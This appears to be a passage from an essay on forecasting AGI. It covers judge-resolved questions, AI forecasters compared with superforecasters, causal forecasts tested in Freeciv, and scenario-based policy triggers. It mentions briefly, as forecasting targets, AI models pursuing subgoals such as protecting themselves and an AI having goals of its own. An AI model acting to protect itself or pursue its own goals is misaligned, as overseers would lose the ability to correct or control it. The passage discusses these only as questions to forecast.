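Another way to settle a vague question is to name the person who will answer it. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters thought this 1 per cent likely, and domain experts 9 per cent.

Naming Bostrom as the judge meant that nobody had to write a definition in 2022 that would still make sense in 2030. Written criteria also tend to be narrower than the idea they represent, whereas Bostrom can consider whatever evidence exists when he decides. His views are well known, so forecasters can guess roughly what standard he will apply.

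Forecasters still have to guess what counts as AGI, because Bostrom's standard replaces the missing definition. He might raise that standard as systems improve, or say only that AGI "arguably" exists. If he hasn't said by 2030 that AGI exists, he may think it doesn't, or he may just not have commented.

The forecasts also combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about what Bostrom would call AGI. Two people could agree about AI, both seeing a 20 per cent chance that it will do most cognitive work as well as humans by 2030. If one sees a 45 per cent chance that Bostrom would call such a system AGI and the other sees a 5 per cent chance, their forecasts will be 9 per cent and 1 per cent, the same as those of the experts and the superforecasters.

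When a forecasting question needs a judge to decide the outcome, the answer is of little use to people who don't trust that judge. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, one indicator was whether a panel of experts, chosen by the worried side, would agree that someone had found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem. A "yes" would have cut the median worried forecast from 25 to 2 per cent and left the unworried median unchanged. Not naming a judge also causes problems. Another question, which named none, asked whether AI models would demonstrate certain subgoals, such as protecting themselves. One participant called the forecast "essentially meaningless" because it depended so heavily on who was judging.

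A panel would probably work better than one person if its members came from each camp and wrote down in advance what would persuade them. It could even give a verdict on whether a superintelligence is conscious. But forecasters would then be predicting expert opinion, and the experts could all be wrong.

### AI forecasters

Panels of skilled people are slow and expensive, and AI can now do much of their work. In November 2026, Alexander wrote that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. The best AI forecasters are mostly specialised systems from forecasting companies, and general models are about six months behind.

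*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (BenWilson, 2026) reports on a contest that Metaculus ran in early 2026. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points per question, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Two equally good teams would produce a lead that large by chance about a quarter of the time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes another comparison, in which the Forecasting Research Institute ranks AI systems against superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. It objects that people can settle some of the questions with sports databases or climate records, and that the top systems may be copying prices from prediction markets. As evidence of copying, it cites a correlation of 0.994 between market prices and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model.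 Even if the rankings are fair, they may not carry over to forecasts about superintelligence. A system that copies a good market will be accurate, but it has nothing reliable to copy on a question that won't resolve for decades.

Indicator questions also need conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens. Alexander reports that the institute tested AI on these about a year earlier and found it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because it didn't quite understand the concept. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse at conditional forecasts than top superforecasters, and they wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person. The institute is preparing a test that should give a clearer answer.

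Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead readers about what causes what. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who says AI would be more dangerous if the United States passed certain regulations. The forecaster may think that the regulations would help but that Congress would pass them only if AI had already become alarming. A causal forecast would compare a world that has the regulations with an otherwise identical world that doesn't.

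Alexander describes a way to get closer to this. The forecaster adds other factors, such as how alarming AI has become, and estimates the chance of every combination. With ten factors, this would be an unreasonable amount of work for people, but an AI could do it at modest cost. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

The institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can save a game and play it many times from the same point to see the range of outcomes. They can then reload it, change only one thing and play it many times again. The difference between the two sets of results is the true effect of the change, which they can compare with the AI's forecast.

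Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but sees no obvious reason why the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting should differ between the two. One possible reason is that Freeciv has fixed rules and a limited number of factors that can affect the result, while causal forecasts about the world often fail because of a factor nobody thought to include. Success in the game would still be progress, because it would show that an AI understands what a causal question is.

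AI forecasters, like the best human forecasters, have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Language models learn from what people write, so they may have picked up people's mistakes. If an AI and a panel of superforecasters agree that superintelligence is far off, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts would be.

### Scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios instead of trying to settle on a date. Governments could prepare for several AI futures, including some in which AGI arrives very soon, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They could prioritise measures that would help in most of these futures, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test AI systems well.

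Different policies would respond to different evidence. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, so security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests. Help for workers can wait until there is evidence of job losses, although governments need years to build the systems that deliver that help.

Sarma and colleagues also want governments to set triggers for reassessing their plans. They suggest two: AI completing several-week software projects without help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. If either happens, planners should revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios. The wording of these triggers matters as much as that of a forecast. "More than half of AI research" could refer to hours, tasks or discoveries, and most of the data belongs to AI companies.

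Later in the same report, however, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has passed professional exams and outgrown benchmarks that were meant to last for years, yet no single achievement changed policy dramatically. They conclude that indicators are useful for "structuring ongoing assessment", not for committing to a response in advance. This is realistic, but it gives up much of what makes a trigger useful, because without a commitment people can always find a reason to discount the latest evidence. A government could instead commit only to holding a review and publishing its decision and reasons within two months.

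One objection to this approach is that it avoids the question of who is right. Sarma and colleagues say their framework doesn't require an answer about when AGI will arrive. That works for cheap measures. If a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage should AGI arrive by 2030, it is worthwhile for anyone who sees at least a 1 per cent chance of AGI by then, so people who say 5 per cent and 50 per cent can both support it. If the measure costs $20 billion, the threshold is 20 per cent and they will disagree. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that precautions can be expensive in ways that are hard to see, for example when strict rules favour large companies or discourage useful research.

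Planners also can't prepare for everything, and deciding that a scenario is plausible enough to include is a forecast, even if nobody writes down a number. Some preparations conflict. Giving a few officials the power to control an AI may be sensible if the main danger is that the AI has goals of its own, but it could make things worse if the main danger is an obedient AI in the wrong hands. A government that has to choose needs some view about which kind of AI is more likely.
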